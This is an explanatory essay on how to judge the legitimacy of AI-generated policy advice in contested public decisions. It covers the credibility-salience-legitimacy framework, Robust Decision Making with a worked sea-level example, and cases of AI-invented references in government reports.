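# Judging the legitimacy of AI-generated advice before it is used in contested decisions

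## AI advice, contested decisions and deep uncertainty

AI-generated advice is analysis, forecasts, options or recommendations produced wholly or largely by an AI model for people who will make the decision themselves. In ordinary policy work, government officials now ask language models (AI models that read and write text) to summarise research, draft policy papers and suggest how the public might react to an announcement. Some of this work informs contested decisions, which are public decisions where the affected parties disagree about values as well as facts. For example, when a government considers closing schools during an epidemic, parents, teachers and doctors may disagree about how fast the infection spreads among children. Even if they agreed on that, they could still disagree about how much lost schooling is worth accepting to prevent illness.

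Sustainability science studies how knowledge can serve both human development and the environment. Researchers in the field hold that knowledge influences action when it is credible, salient (relevant to the decision and on time) and legitimate. They consider advice legitimate when its makers produced it fairly and respected the differing values and interests of those it affects. What would make AI-generated advice legitimate in this sense, and how much of that can anyone judge before a government acts?

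### Advice and automated decisions

An automated decision takes effect without a person making it. If a program calculates a tax penalty and sends out the notice, the case is closed unless the taxpayer appeals. Advice has an effect only if someone chooses to follow it. A minister, a council or a health board can accept or reject it, and voters or a court can then ask them for their reasons.

Answering a parliamentary question in *Treasury*, Rigby (2026) said that the UK Treasury uses AI to help prepare policy advice but not to draft legislation. Officials use HMT-GPT, an internal AI tool, and Microsoft's Copilot when they produce policy drafts, and they are expected to apply their own judgement to the resulting advice.

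In practice, the line between advice and decision can blur. An official who signs whatever the model recommends is no longer treating its output as advice. Much of the influence of advice also comes early, when somebody chooses which evidence and options to present. A council that receives three options may never learn that there was a fourth, and nobody can appeal against the omission of an option they never heard of. Remedies that suit automated decisions therefore address only part of the problem, and much of the advice's legitimacy depends on how it was produced.

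That can be hard to reconstruct. Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reported from a Freedom of Information request that the UK Ministry of Defence keeps no central record of such use. Individual staff are responsible for checking AI-generated information.

### What the advice now consists of

Much AI-generated advice is summary. A rapid evidence review condenses the research on a question into something a policy team can use within weeks, but the work is slow enough to hold up policy. Lamond, Illescue and Pawelek (2025) gave this delay as the reason for bringing AI into the reviews at the UK Department for Business and Trade in *Transforming Rapid Evidence Assessments with Artificial Intelligence*.

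*AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports a small experiment in which two junior researchers separately reviewed how the spread of technology affects UK growth and productivity. They had the same briefing and criteria for including studies, but one used ChatGPT 4, Claude 2 and two AI search tools for research papers, while the other used none of these. The AI-assisted review took 90.5 hours, 23% less than the 117.75 hours for the other review. Analysing the papers took less than half as long with AI, but the first draft was weaker and needed 27 hours of revision, compared with about 18 for the other draft.

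The experiment ran from January to March 2024, so the hours are a poor guide to what a model could do in late 2026, but the content of the two reviews is of more lasting interest. One cited 20 studies and the other 22, and only four appeared in both. Each review reached three conclusions, two of which were similar. For the third, the researcher working without AI recommended making markets between businesses more transparent, while the researcher using AI urged manufacturers to adopt robotics. Egan and colleagues judged both reference lists credible and the two finished reviews similar in quality. They attributed the small overlap partly to the search tools and partly to the researchers' judgement, but the experiment cannot separate the two because it had only one researcher on each side. Two people without AI might have diverged nearly as much. Still, a minister would have received only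 one of these reviews, with no sign that an equally credible one made a different recommendation.

How officials set up the model also matters. Turobov and Coyle (2026), in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, tested four ways of using language models on 63 United Nations texts and found no technical criterion for choosing among them. They treat the choice as a matter of governance because it trades speed and cost against depth and oversight, and shapes the evidence on which a government will act. Standards for good synthesis also vary by field. Avis (2026), in research on AI tools that write rapid evidence reviews for international development, stresses that the norms there differ significantly from those in health research.

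The Institute for Government, a British think tank, says language models are increasingly useful, and increasingly used, for drawing evidence together and suggesting a policy to achieve a given goal. Thomas-Symonds (2026), in *Cabinet Office*, told Parliament that UK departments drafting legislation most commonly use AI to check and critique their drafts.

A more elaborate kind of option paper is still at the research stage. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, searched for combinations of measures against harms that AI might do in the media, such as political manipulation. Members of the public had suggested 31 measures against that one harm, which makes just over two billion possible combinations. A language model rewrote short stories about the harm as if a given combination were in force, and a model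 set up to match lay people's ratings scored how severe and widespread the harm still looked. The program then looked for combinations with a high value of

$$F = \alpha M - \beta C + \gamma D,$$

where $M$ is the reduction in perceived harm, $C$ the cost as a panel of experts estimated it, and $D$ the public's support for the measures. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ come from the user. With equal weights the search returned a few cheap and popular measures; with most of the weight on harm it returned a long and varied list. $M$ records how much better the stories sounded, which may be some distance from how much harm a law would prevent, and Barnett and colleagues want such simulations to support decision-makers and never to replace them. Their results also show how far a recommendation can move when only the weights change. Those weights are judgements about what matters.

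Simulated populations are a third form of advice. Singapore's government technology agency has built an app, Echo, in which AI personas based on transcripts of real focus groups react to a draft announcement before the public sees it. GovTech Singapore's *Before It Goes Public* describes a trial on a sample Budget announcement, a $2 billion top-up to a scheme that co-funds pay rises for lower-wage workers over three years. The persona of a small-business owner produced objections about cost, regulation and staffing. Another, labelled a critical intellectual, produced a question about what would change after the three years. Better wording might answer some of the business owner's objections, but the question about what happens afterwards concerns the policy itself. The agency says that the personas yield hypotheses to test on real people and do not represent public opinion.

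The warning is well founded. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a study for the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, found that synthetic survey respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. A companion article, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), reported that surveys of "digital twins", AI stand-ins for human respondents, estimated the public mood poorly and were especially inaccurate for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Pew did not test Echo, but such errors are a problem in contested decisions because they can suggest some conflicts that don't exist and hide some dissent.

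### Deep uncertainty

Some decisions are hard even though the odds are known. An insurer cannot tell which houses will burn down next year, but it can use long records of fires to set a premium that covers the losses. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished this ordinary risk from uncertainty that nobody can calculate.

Deep uncertainty is wider than Knight's category because it includes disagreement. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from RAND, the US research institute that developed much of the field, defines it as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know or cannot agree on at least one of three things: the models that describe how the main forces in a system relate to each other, the probabilities of the important variables, and how to value the possible outcomes.

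The Channel Tunnel between England and France shows what can go wrong with the model of the system. Most forecasts of passenger numbers left out competition from low-cost airlines and the price cuts ferry operators would make in response. Twenty years after it opened in 1994, the tunnel still carried less traffic than planners had expected. A wider margin of error around the same forecast would have helped investors little if the forecasters had not considered the airlines.

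Climate policy analysts have long disagreed about whether to assign probabilities to future climate outcomes. Many hold that nobody can derive reliable odds for the climate late in this century, because so much depends on future emissions, and so on choices people have yet to make. Others reply that if experts decline to give odds, people who know less will make up their own. Both have a point, and the side an adviser takes will affect the advice.

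Deep uncertainty and contested decisions overlap in the last part of the definition, which concerns values, but they are not the same. Everybody may know what a new prison will do to a neighbourhood and still fight over where to put it. The residents of a village may all want the same future but have no idea how fast the sea will rise. The cases that trouble governments most tend to involve both problems.

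Expert advisers usually settle on the most likely future, or on one set of probabilities, and then compute the best option. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that under deep uncertainty this approach can undermine trust and get in the way of good decisions. For example, opponents of a policy based on a forecast can attack the forecast without ever discussing the policy, which may be sound even if the forecast is wrong. Lempert is a principal developer of the alternative that RAND promotes, so the argument that it would repair trust comes from a proponent. Practitioners of the alternative accept that predicting and then optimising is often the better method where the odds are well understood.

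### Robust Decision Making

That alternative is Robust Decision Making, an iterative way of using computer models to test plans against many futures instead of forecasting one. A robust strategy performs well, compared with other strategies, over a wide range of plausible futures.

1. The parties to the decision propose strategies. They also set out what they want to achieve, what they are unsure about, and which model they will use to connect actions with results.
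2. Analysts run every strategy through the model in a large number of futures, each with a different combination of assumptions, and store the results.
3. They look for the conditions under which each strategy fails. Statistical programs can search the results for a short description of the failures, for example that a reservoir plan runs short when rainfall drops by a tenth and the population grows by a third.
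4. The parties compare the trade-offs. One plan may be cheap in most futures and ruinous in a few, another never cheap and never ruinous.
5. They revise the strategies to mend the weaknesses they have found, or go back and change the aims, and run the tests again.

Analysts tested the 2016 regional transport plan for Sacramento, California, against 10,000 futures that differed in factors such as fuel prices, employment and the miles people drove. Lempert (2025) demonstrates the method in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, looking for a mix of carbon taxes and subsidies for new technology that holds up across futures.

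The loop shows the conditions under which each plan fails and the consequences of being wrong, without necessarily ranking the plans. The participants still have to choose, and a small example helps show how much discretion this leaves them.

### A coastal town

A hypothetical town facing a rising sea can build a wall, protect itself in stages, or relocate the streets most at risk. A real analysis would consider thousands of futures, but this example uses only two, low and high sea-level rise, to keep the arithmetic short. The costs below are totals in millions, including damage. An option's regret in a given future is how much more it costs than the cheapest option in that future.

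| Option | Cost, low rise | Cost, high rise | Regret, low rise | Regret, high rise | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 60 | 100 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Stages | 40 | 115 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Relocation | 90 | 90 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

If the rise is low, protection in stages is cheapest at 40, and a town that had built the wall would have overspent by 20. If the rise is high, relocation is cheapest at 90, and the town would have overspent by 10.

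An adviser who predicts first needs a probability. Let $p$ be the probability of high rise. The expected cost of each option is its average over the two futures, weighted by how likely they are:

$$\text{Wall: } 60 + 40p \qquad \text{Stages: } 40 + 75p \qquad \text{Relocation: } 90$$

Protection in stages and the wall have the same expected cost when $40 + 75p = 60 + 40p$, which gives $p = 20/35$, or about 0.57. The wall and relocation have the same expected cost when $60 + 40p = 90$, which gives $p = 0.75$. So protection in stages has the lowest expected cost when $p$ is below about 0.57, the wall between about 0.57 and 0.75, and relocation above 0.75. An adviser who believes high rise has a 30% chance will recommend protection in stages, which has an expected cost of 62.5 million, against 72 million for the wall.

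Another adviser may decline to put a number on $p$ and look instead for the option with the smallest maximum regret, a rule that goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage. The maximum regret, shown in the last column of the table, is 20 for the wall, 25 for stages and 50 for relocation, so this adviser recommends the wall. Both advisers worked from the same costs and used long-established methods, and the council now has two sound but conflicting recommendations. A third adviser, who wants the lowest bill in the worst case, would recommend relocation because it never costs more than 90.

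The regret rule also allows whoever draws up the list of options to change the advice by removing an option that would not have won. If the council finds relocation politically impossible and strikes it from the list before the analysis starts, the wall becomes the best option under high rise, at 100. The wall's maximum regret is still 20, but that of stages drops from 25 to 15. The recommendation therefore switches from the wall to stages, even though the costs of both are unchanged.

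Running more futures does not remove such choices. Suppose that analysts test 1,000 futures and prefer the option that is cheapest in the largest number of them. Stages will win if 900 of the futures have low rise, but relocation will win if 700 have high rise. The selection of futures then affects the result as a probability would, though nobody has stated one. Philosophers who have examined the method worry that the appeal of robust strategies may rest on similar hidden judgements of likelihood. They also ask why a strategy that does well enough in many futures should be preferable to the best available one. These doubts apply mainly when analysts use robustness as a rule for picking a winner, and less when they use the method to show the trade-offs.

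For the town, that would mean showing the council the two crossing points, 0.57 and 0.75, and letting the members debate where $p$ lies relative to them. Two members who put $p$ at 0.2 and 0.5 should both choose stages if they care about expected cost, so their disagreement over the science would not affect their choice. It would also mean looking for a better option than the three on the table, perhaps a staged plan that fixes in advance which measured sea level triggers the next stage. The table so far includes only money, and the order of the options can change again once the council puts a value on keeping a neighbourhood together.

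An AI model asked what the town should do could give any of these answers and defend it competently. A resident who reads only "build the wall" cannot tell whether the advice is based on a forecast, a rule about regret, or a list of options from which someone had removed relocation.

### Four proposed properties

Four properties might make AI advice legitimate to the people it affects. Revisability means that people can change the advice's assumptions and conclusions, visibly and by a known procedure, when evidence or values change. Debatability means that people who disagree can find, challenge and replace the assumptions that drive its conclusions. Co-production means that experts produce knowledge together with the people who will use it or feel its effects. Locality means that the advice fits a particular place and that place's knowledge and public. These ideas come from separate literatures,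 and no known study has validated them as a set, so they are not an established standard.

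## Credibility, salience and legitimacy

Much of the thinking about legitimate advice goes back to researchers at Harvard University who asked why governments ignore so much good environmental science. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, observed that scientists who hoped to influence policy had concentrated on credibility, relying on peer review and keeping politics at a distance. Their work could still fail in other ways. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, a large scientific review from the 1990s, was largely ignored by its main audience, the governments that had signed the biodiversity treaty, because the questions it addressed hardly interested them. In the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, participants from developing countries objected that it included too few of their scientists.

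The group summarized its findings in a journal article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), arguing that institutions do better when they raise credibility, salience and legitimacy together.

### Three judgements by an audience

A forecast that gives the amount of rain but not when it will start lacks salience for a farmer who needs to know when to plant. Information can also lose salience by arriving too late or covering too large a region. Credibility is an audience's belief that the information is scientifically plausible and technically adequate. Legitimacy is the audience's belief that the process was unbiased and fair, which depends on who took part, who chose them, and how they produced and checked the information.

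A thought experiment from Cash and colleagues helps to distinguish salience, credibility and legitimacy. Suppose one scientist advises one official. If they never talk, the scientist may well study the wrong question, which is a problem of salience. If a second scientist gives conflicting advice, the official must decide which of them to believe, so credibility matters. If several more officials with different interests are involved, they will want to know who framed the problem, whose concerns reached the agenda and which options the scientists left out. These are questions of legitimacy, and they hardly arise when a scientist advises only one official.

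Credibility, salience and legitimacy are all judgements, and different audiences can judge the same advice differently. A state government may trust its own survey of an aquifer because the state's best geologists carried it out and other experts reviewed it, but landowners may distrust it because the geologists don't know the local conditions. The state may think its pumping rules are legitimate because it owns the water, while landowners object that they had no say in rules that affect their livelihoods. Legitimacy in this framework is a matter of perception, which is separate from whether the advice deserves acceptance.

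Most people can't check technical work themselves, so they judge its credibility by whether the process looked scientific, whether recognised experts took part, and whether the organisation behind it has been right before.

### Thresholds and tensions

Cash and colleagues claim that advice influences action only if several audiences find it salient enough, credible enough and legitimate enough at the same time. If $S$, $C$ and $L$ stand for the three qualities as one audience sees them, the advice needs

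$$S \ge s, \quad C \ge c \quad \text{and} \quad L \ge l,$$

where $s$, $c$ and $l$ are the lowest levels that the audience will accept. This is different from adding up a score. With a total score, excellent science could compensate for an unfair process, but with thresholds it can't. *From regional climate models to usable information* applies the same rule to climate projections, treating them as usable only when they have enough of each quality.

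The thresholds vary between issues and can shift over time. Cash and colleagues claim only that thresholds exist, and they don't try to locate them. This makes the claim hard to test. If farmers ignore a forecast, a researcher can always conclude afterwards that one of the three qualities was too low. A real test would require someone to rate the advice before its audience responded.

The supporting evidence is broad but mostly qualitative. The group reviewed earlier research, held workshops with practitioners and compared cases in water management, El Niño forecasting, crop breeding and fisheries. According to *Volcano alert level systems*, the 2003 article drew on more than 30 case studies. The researchers used such cases both to develop and to illustrate the framework, so the cases are weaker evidence than an independent test would be.

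Raising one quality can lower another, though the same effort sometimes raises both.

| Attempt to raise | Possible loss | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Salience, by involving decision-makers | The science looks political; some parties object to who got in | Local knowledge improves the science; more groups have a say |
| Credibility, by isolating the scientists or recruiting a wider range of them | Isolation stops users from shaping the questions and shuts people out | Wider recruitment brings new questions and previously excluded experts |
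| Legitimacy, by including more parties | The work drifts away from what the decision-maker needs, or looks political | Users get closer to the research agenda; more kinds of knowledge come in |

In conventional crop-breeding programmes, scientists feared that involving farmers would prevent standardised field trials and so damage the credibility of the results. They kept farmers out and produced crops that sometimes lacked the taste or storage life farmers wanted. CIMMYT, the international maize and wheat centre in Mexico, then began to test several ways of dividing the work between breeders and farmers. Cash and colleagues wrote too early to report whether any of these arrangements succeeded.

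### El Niño forecasts for farmers

El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, disrupts rainfall across much of the world, and climatologists can often predict it months ahead. In 1994 US government agencies and the universities of Hawaii and Guam set up a centre to supply forecasts to Pacific islands with ties to the United States. Its staff met regularly with water managers, farmers, emergency officials and the fishing industry. These groups told the modellers what information would help them, and local agencies supplied measurements of rainfall and streamflow. The centre could then forecast how the flow of a particular river would change, or how rainfall would differ between two sides of an island. The local agencies could stop taking part if the forecasts were not useful.

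Southern Africa had forecasts but no comparable organisation to connect forecasters with farmers. A research institute at Columbia University in New York took on part of this role but struggled as a foreign organisation. Farmers often received forecasts late, didn't know how to interpret them, or lacked the means to act on them.

Seasonal climate forecasts in Zimbabwe are an example of how such advice can fail. In *Evaluating the value of seasonal climate forecasts for subsistence farmers*, Patt describes a loss of trust after the 1997–98 season, when farmers believed that the forecast had been wrong. One apparent error could reduce trust for years. Many farmers had taken the 1997 forecast to mean that no rain would fall, although it gave only probabilities. They also had reasons to doubt its legitimacy, because it could seem to displace the village's own ways of predicting rain and to serve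 bankers, who restricted credit, more than farmers. The forecast was also less salient because it covered the whole country, and by the time it had passed through national, provincial and local meetings, farmers might already have bought their seed. Sometimes the local shop didn't stock the variety that suited the forecast, a problem that more credible, salient or legitimate advice would not have solved.

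Researchers from Boston University and the University of Zimbabwe tried to find out how much better communication could achieve. They began with betting games for almost 100 subsistence farmers from seven communities, using a modified roulette wheel with one area for good rains and another for drought. A bet on maize paid 5 Zimbabwe dollars for good rains and nothing for drought. A bet on millet paid 3 dollars for good rains and 2 for drought. If $q$ is the chance of good rains, the average payments are

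$$\text{Maize: } 5q \qquad \text{Millet: } 3q + 2(1-q) = 2 + q.$$

Maize is therefore the better bet when $q$ is above one half. The farmers changed their bets as the researchers changed the sizes of the two areas. In a simpler game, where one colour was always the better choice, almost everyone placed some bets on the other colour at the start of the session. By the end, almost half the farmers put every bet on the better colour, including close to 60% of the women and just over 30% of the men. Many farmers who had misread the 1997 forecast might have used it well with some practice.

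The team then held workshops in four villages, where farmers discussed the coming season's forecast and how to adapt their planting. IEMA's *El Niño forecasts help farmers* (2005) reported that farmers who used the forecasts to decide when and what to plant had higher yields of crops such as maize. Farmers chose whether to use the forecasts, so part of the gain may reflect other differences between those who did and those who didn't. Zimbabwe's weather service already broadcast the forecasts on the radio, and the workshops added explanation and discussion. These may have led farmers to find the forecasts easier to understand, more relevant and fairer, so the result can't show how much legitimacy contributed.

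### Who counts the cod

The dispute over northern cod in Canada was closer to a contested decision. Before the stock off Newfoundland and Labrador collapsed in the early 1990s, government scientists estimated its size partly from the catches of the offshore fleet. Offshore crews said the stock was healthy. Inshore fishermen were catching fewer fish, but the scientists had no comparable way to include the inshore observations.

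The inshore fishermen doubted the credibility of the estimates, but Cash and colleagues regard the fishermen's main complaint as one about legitimacy, because the fishermen thought it unfair that the assessment considered only the other fleet's experience. The fishermen also believed that the scientific committee shared the political leanings of the fisheries department, to which it was closely connected. The department later opened its assessments to more groups, and preliminary interviews suggested that this improved both legitimacy and credibility.

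In this case the excluded group also had information that the scientists needed, but that will not always be true. People who turn out to be wrong about the fish may still have a good claim to be heard, because the quota determines their income.

### Boundary work

Sociologists first used the term boundary work for the ways scientists mark science off from other activities. The Harvard group also uses it for connecting the two sides, and *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* names three functions. Communication is a repeated exchange between experts and users, ideally early enough to influence the questions. Translation helps each side understand the other's language, for instance by explaining what a 40% chance of drought means for planting. Mediation deals with conflicts between the parties' interests, including disputes over who may take part and what counts as evidence.

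In southwest Nebraska, farmers draw water from a shrinking aquifer. Since the 1970s, a local water district and a county extension agent, who advises farmers, have organised computer modelling of the aquifer. Farmers and state officials choose the questions, such as what effect a cap on pumping or a switch from corn to wheat would have. Federal scientists build the models and submit their work to peer review. University researchers add economics and agronomy, and the district's technicians measure the water in local wells.

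Cash and colleagues attribute much of this arrangement's legitimacy to the accountability of the people in the middle. A locally elected board hires the extension agent, who also answers to a department of the state university. The district's manager can lose the job if the local board is dissatisfied, but must also obey state regulations. Farmers' questions can reach the modellers through these intermediaries, while the modellers keep control of their methods. Some water districts in Texas had no such links, and by the late 1990s they wanted to limit pumping but lacked the information to persuade their voters that limits were worthwhile.

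The right kind of boundary work also depends on how people intend to use the knowledge. According to a summary by IISD, a think tank on sustainable development, a later study of international agricultural research distinguished between understanding a complex issue, supporting a decision and informing a negotiation. The study also found that intermediaries have to manage differences in power to keep the knowledge from becoming politicised. Contested decisions often resemble negotiations, even when the adviser's instructions mention only a decision.

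### CRELE and four trade-offs

Many later authors prefer "relevance" to "salience" and shorten the framework's name to CRELE, for credibility, relevance and legitimacy. Some use CRELE+IT, which adds iterativity, a continuing exchange in which the participants learn from earlier successes and failures. *Advancing Relevance, Credibility, Legitimacy, and Effectiveness as a Heuristic for Local-Parallel Scenarios* (2021), which draws on climate planning in New Zealand, treats iterativity as part of effectiveness. Effectiveness is how much the work helps to solve the problem, which people can establish only after using the results.

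In 2014 Sarkki and colleagues identified four trade-offs that advisers face. One is over personal time, because people who help to connect science and policy have less time for their existing work. Another is between clarity and complexity. A minister can act on a short, firm message, but a careful account of the uncertainties may be more credible and fairer to those who disagree. A third is between speed and quality, since checking evidence and building consensus both take time. The last, which Sarkki and colleagues call push and pull, is between answering the questions policymakers ask and investigating problems they haven't yet noticed.

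These trade-offs are more practical than a general warning that credibility and legitimacy may conflict, because they describe choices an adviser makes during the work. For example, an office with two weeks to prepare a briefing can decide openly whether to spend the second week checking sources or hearing objections.

### Advice at the World Health Organization

Gopinathan, Hoffman and Ottersen (2018), in *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization*, applied the framework to public health. In 2016 they interviewed 35 senior staff at the organisation's headquarters about how to set up expert committees. They replaced "credibility" with "quality" because they wanted to find features that might make advice good and fair regardless of what its audience thought.

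The staff described many of the tensions that the Harvard group had found. Under time pressure they tended to invite experts they already knew, who often shared similar views. Much of the recognised expertise on some topics was in a few rich countries, and one interviewee said that experts there might have no idea of the conditions in which others would have to apply their guidelines. Strict rules on conflicts of interest protected a committee's reputation but could exclude the people who knew most about a drug. The staff disagreed about how hard these choices were. One thought that some technical fields had too few experts for geographical balance, while another insisted that anyone who looked hard enough could find suitable people.

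During the 2009 influenza pandemic, the WHO tried to protect the quality of its emergency committee's advice by keeping the members' names secret, but the secrecy damaged the advice's legitimacy. The WHO's director-general said it withheld the names to protect the members from commercial and other influence. Critics in the *British Medical Journal* objected that outsiders could not examine the members' interests. A review committee later found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the advice, but told the WHO to disclose the members' identities and relevant relationships in future.

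One interviewee said the WHO sometimes convened expert committees for political cover when it had little need of technical help. Another said the WHO could publish controversial advice with a note attributing it to the experts alone. An official could use an AI model in the same way, by presenting an unpopular option as the result of an analysis.

Gopinathan and colleagues interviewed only people inside the WHO, so their study records what organisers believe makes advice legitimate. Governments, patients or health workers might have given different answers.

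### Objections to the framework

Heink and colleagues complained in 2015 that researchers use the framework's terms inconsistently. The studies above show this inconsistency. Cash and colleagues treat credibility as an audience's judgement, while Gopinathan and colleagues looked for standards of quality that hold regardless of the audience. Definitions of legitimacy also vary, and some combine the perception that research is fair with an ethical requirement that it be fair. Two studies can therefore both report "high legitimacy" after measuring different things.

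*Advancing Relevance, Credibility, Legitimacy, and Effectiveness as a Heuristic for Local-Parallel Scenarios* defends the framework as a rule of thumb, arguing that people who plan for climate change locally need something simple more than a formal method of evaluation. This defence is fair when the purpose is to remind a planning team to consult people. It is less persuasive when someone wants to compare two pieces of advice or reject one, because the result may depend on which definition the assessor used. The rule of thumb may not even change practice much. Elsawah and colleagues observed in 2020 that researchers often quote papers of this kind but rarely follow their recommendations.

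Dunn and Laing argued in 2017 that CRELE suits the people who supply information better than the policymakers who need it. They proposed four other criteria: applicability, comprehensiveness, timing and accessibility. The contrast is less sharp than it first appears, because the 2002 paper already included timing and applicability in salience, and the farmers in Nebraska set the questions. But Dunn and Laing were right that a checklist for scientists can miss what an official needs. Their own list has a different gap, since advice could meet all four criteria even if nobody had listened to the people it affects.

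In a reply the same year, Tangney argued that the proposed replacement was flawed. Tangney also criticised CRELE, less severely, but accepted that CRELE's criteria matter when decision-makers use evidence. The exchange gives some reason to ask whose needs the three criteria describe, but little reason to abandon them.

A more political objection is that the framework does not adequately cover power or who gains and loses from a decision. Cash and Belloy responded in 2020 by describing four pressures on the relationship between knowledge and action. People increasingly have to combine different forms of knowledge across local and global scales. Inequality affects who can take part and who bears the harm. Public trust in science has weakened. Digital technology gives many more people access to information, blurs the line between citizens and scientists, and lets institutions, businesses and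 community groups influence opinion through social media.

This response extends the framework to more kinds of conflict but doesn't settle how to weigh them. If a historically disadvantaged group considers a process illegitimate while most other participants are satisfied, the three criteria don't determine whose judgement should prevail. The discussion of digital technology predates the wide use of language models. It covers how people share and contest information, but not what happens when an official can get a complete policy paper without consulting anyone.

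### When the text has no institution behind it

Practitioners have usually obtained credibility, salience and legitimacy from institutions. *Institutional partnerships enable long-term use of Earth observations in water security* describes regional centres that help countries use satellite data. The centres gained legitimacy from their place within respected local institutions, credibility from leading scientists, and relevance from users who helped design the services. An official who asks a language model for a policy paper may have none of these supports.

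The official's position resembles the start of the Harvard group's thought experiment, with one adviser and one decision-maker. Salience is easy to achieve because the official can ask for a shorter version, a different region or a reply to an objection, and get it within minutes. Questions of legitimacy can go unnoticed because the other people with an interest in the decision aren't part of the conversation.

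AI models can reproduce the signs by which readers usually judge credibility. Technical vocabulary, measured caution and a long list of references used to suggest that somebody had spent time on a subject, but a model can now produce them whether or not anyone has checked the argument. These signs have therefore become a poorer guide to credibility, though readers can still test individual claims and experts can review the analysis.

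The legitimacy of advice depends on how it was produced, so it can't be judged from the text. Two councils might receive the same three options for a flooded neighbourhood, in identical words. In one, residents helped to decide which options the model should compare, and later read and challenged the draft. In the other, one official typed the question and forwarded the answer. On the framework's definition, residents could reasonably consider the first council's advice legitimate and the second's illegitimate. They need to examine who wrote the model's instructions, who chose the options and the evidence, and who could object. The company that trained the model also made choices, but a council will usually find it much easier to document its own.

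AI models could do some boundary work, such as putting a probabilistic forecast into plain language or answering a farmer's questions about it at any hour. Mediation is harder to delegate to them because, in Nebraska, it depended on people whom both sides could hold to account. Farmers cannot hold a language model to account by voting, though they can vote out a board that relies on one if they know that it does.

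AI also changes the trade-offs that Sarkki and colleagues describe. It can ease the conflict between speed and quality by shortening the search for evidence, although the AI-assisted review that Egan and colleagues studied needed more revision than the one done without AI. AI doesn't shorten public meetings or give residents more time to attend them. As drafting gets faster, consultation will take up a larger share of the schedule, and a hurried department may be more tempted to cut it. Advice may also follow policymakers' own questions more closely, since a model mostly responds to what an official has thought to ask.

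### Invented references

In July 2025 the Australian government published the consulting firm Deloitte's review of a system that automatically penalises jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review cited academic works that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version in October, which disclosed that its staff had used an OpenAI language model, but the firm did not publicly attribute the errors to the model. It agreed to refund the last instalment of its contract, which was worth about 440,000 Australian dollars. The government department said the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed.

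The invented sources were a failure of credibility, since a work that doesn't exist can't support a conclusion. The late disclosure was closer to a failure of legitimacy, because readers of the first version couldn't know how Deloitte had produced it. Correcting the footnotes solved only the first problem. If the recommendations stayed the same without the invented sources, as the department said, they must have rested on something else, and readers would need to know what that was.

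The US case involved a more openly contested subject. In May 2025 the Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) Commission, led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published an assessment of the causes of chronic disease in children. Reporters at the news outlet NOTUS found that seven of its more than 500 references were to studies that apparently didn't exist. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, listed as an author of one of them, said she had not written it. Some researchers whose studies were real said the report had misrepresented their findings. The White House blamed formatting problems and issued a corrected version. Other reporters found traces typical of OpenAI's tools in some of the web links, but the government did not confirm that it had used AI.

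A week before the discovery, the American Farm Bureau Federation, the country's largest farm organisation, had complained that the commission excluded farmers from preparing the report despite many requests to take part. The report raised concerns about pesticides. The federation's complaint was about legitimacy, and it was separate from the problem of the nonexistent studies, since fixing either would have left the other in place.

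The commission met farm groups over the summer, and they welcomed the strategy it published in September. Some health and environmental campaigners then accused the commission of giving in to industry. Including more people had made the process look better to one audience and worse to another, much as Cash and colleagues had warned.

Failures of credibility and legitimacy can still be connected. A reference to a study that doesn't exist suggests that nobody checked the source before publication, and a reader may reasonably wonder what else went unchecked, including objections from people who disagreed. But the two failures need different remedies. Software can check whether a cited work exists, and a careful reader can check whether it supports the claim. A department could do both and still publish well-sourced advice about penalties for jobseekers without asking any jobseekers what the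 analysis should consider.

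## Perceived and normative legitimacy

Perceived legitimacy is an audience's belief that advice or its source is legitimate. Advice has normative legitimacy if it deserves to be accepted, whatever people believe about it. Suppose a department asks jobseekers what an analysis of welfare penalties should consider, and most of them say in a survey that they are satisfied with the resulting advice. Their satisfaction would not show that the advice deserves to be accepted, because they could be wrong to be satisfied.

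### A fact and a verdict

Perceived legitimacy varies by audience and over time, so a claim about it must specify both the audience and the date. Jobseekers may accept the advice in May and reject it in June after a newspaper story, while employers' views stay the same. Researchers usually study these perceptions by asking people. Studying legitimacy as a belief goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, who argued that people obey rulers without being forced to because they believe in the ruler's right to command. That belief may rest on tradition, devotion to an exceptional leader, or the fact that officials follow established rules. A sociologist can record the belief without agreeing that the ruler has this right.

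Anyone who judges normative legitimacy has to give reasons, and philosophers disagree about which reasons count. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, lists several grounds on which they have defended a duty to obey a government: that people consented to it, that they would consent under suitable conditions, that it has treated them fairly, or that it serves them well. Advice imposes no duty to obey, so judging its legitimacy requires deciding only whether officials and the public have good reason to treat it as a fair contribution to the decision.

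Perceived and normative legitimacy are connected, because a resident who calls advice legitimate is making a normative judgment. The survey researcher counts these judgments without deciding whether they are correct. They can be good evidence of normative legitimacy, but only when the residents know how the department produced the advice.

Perceived legitimacy can rise without a rise in normative legitimacy. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) describes an experiment in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang, which found that orderly legal form made policies seem more legitimate to respondents. This held even for the censorship of online speech, and without any guarantee of rights or independent courts. Anyone who thinks people have a right to criticise their government will deny that orderly legal form made the censorship deserve acceptance.

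The opposite could happen in the hypothetical coastal town. The council publishes all its costs, lets residents add options and answers every objection in writing. Then a false rumour spreads that a sea-wall company paid for the analysis. Approval collapses within a week, although nothing about how the council made the advice has changed.

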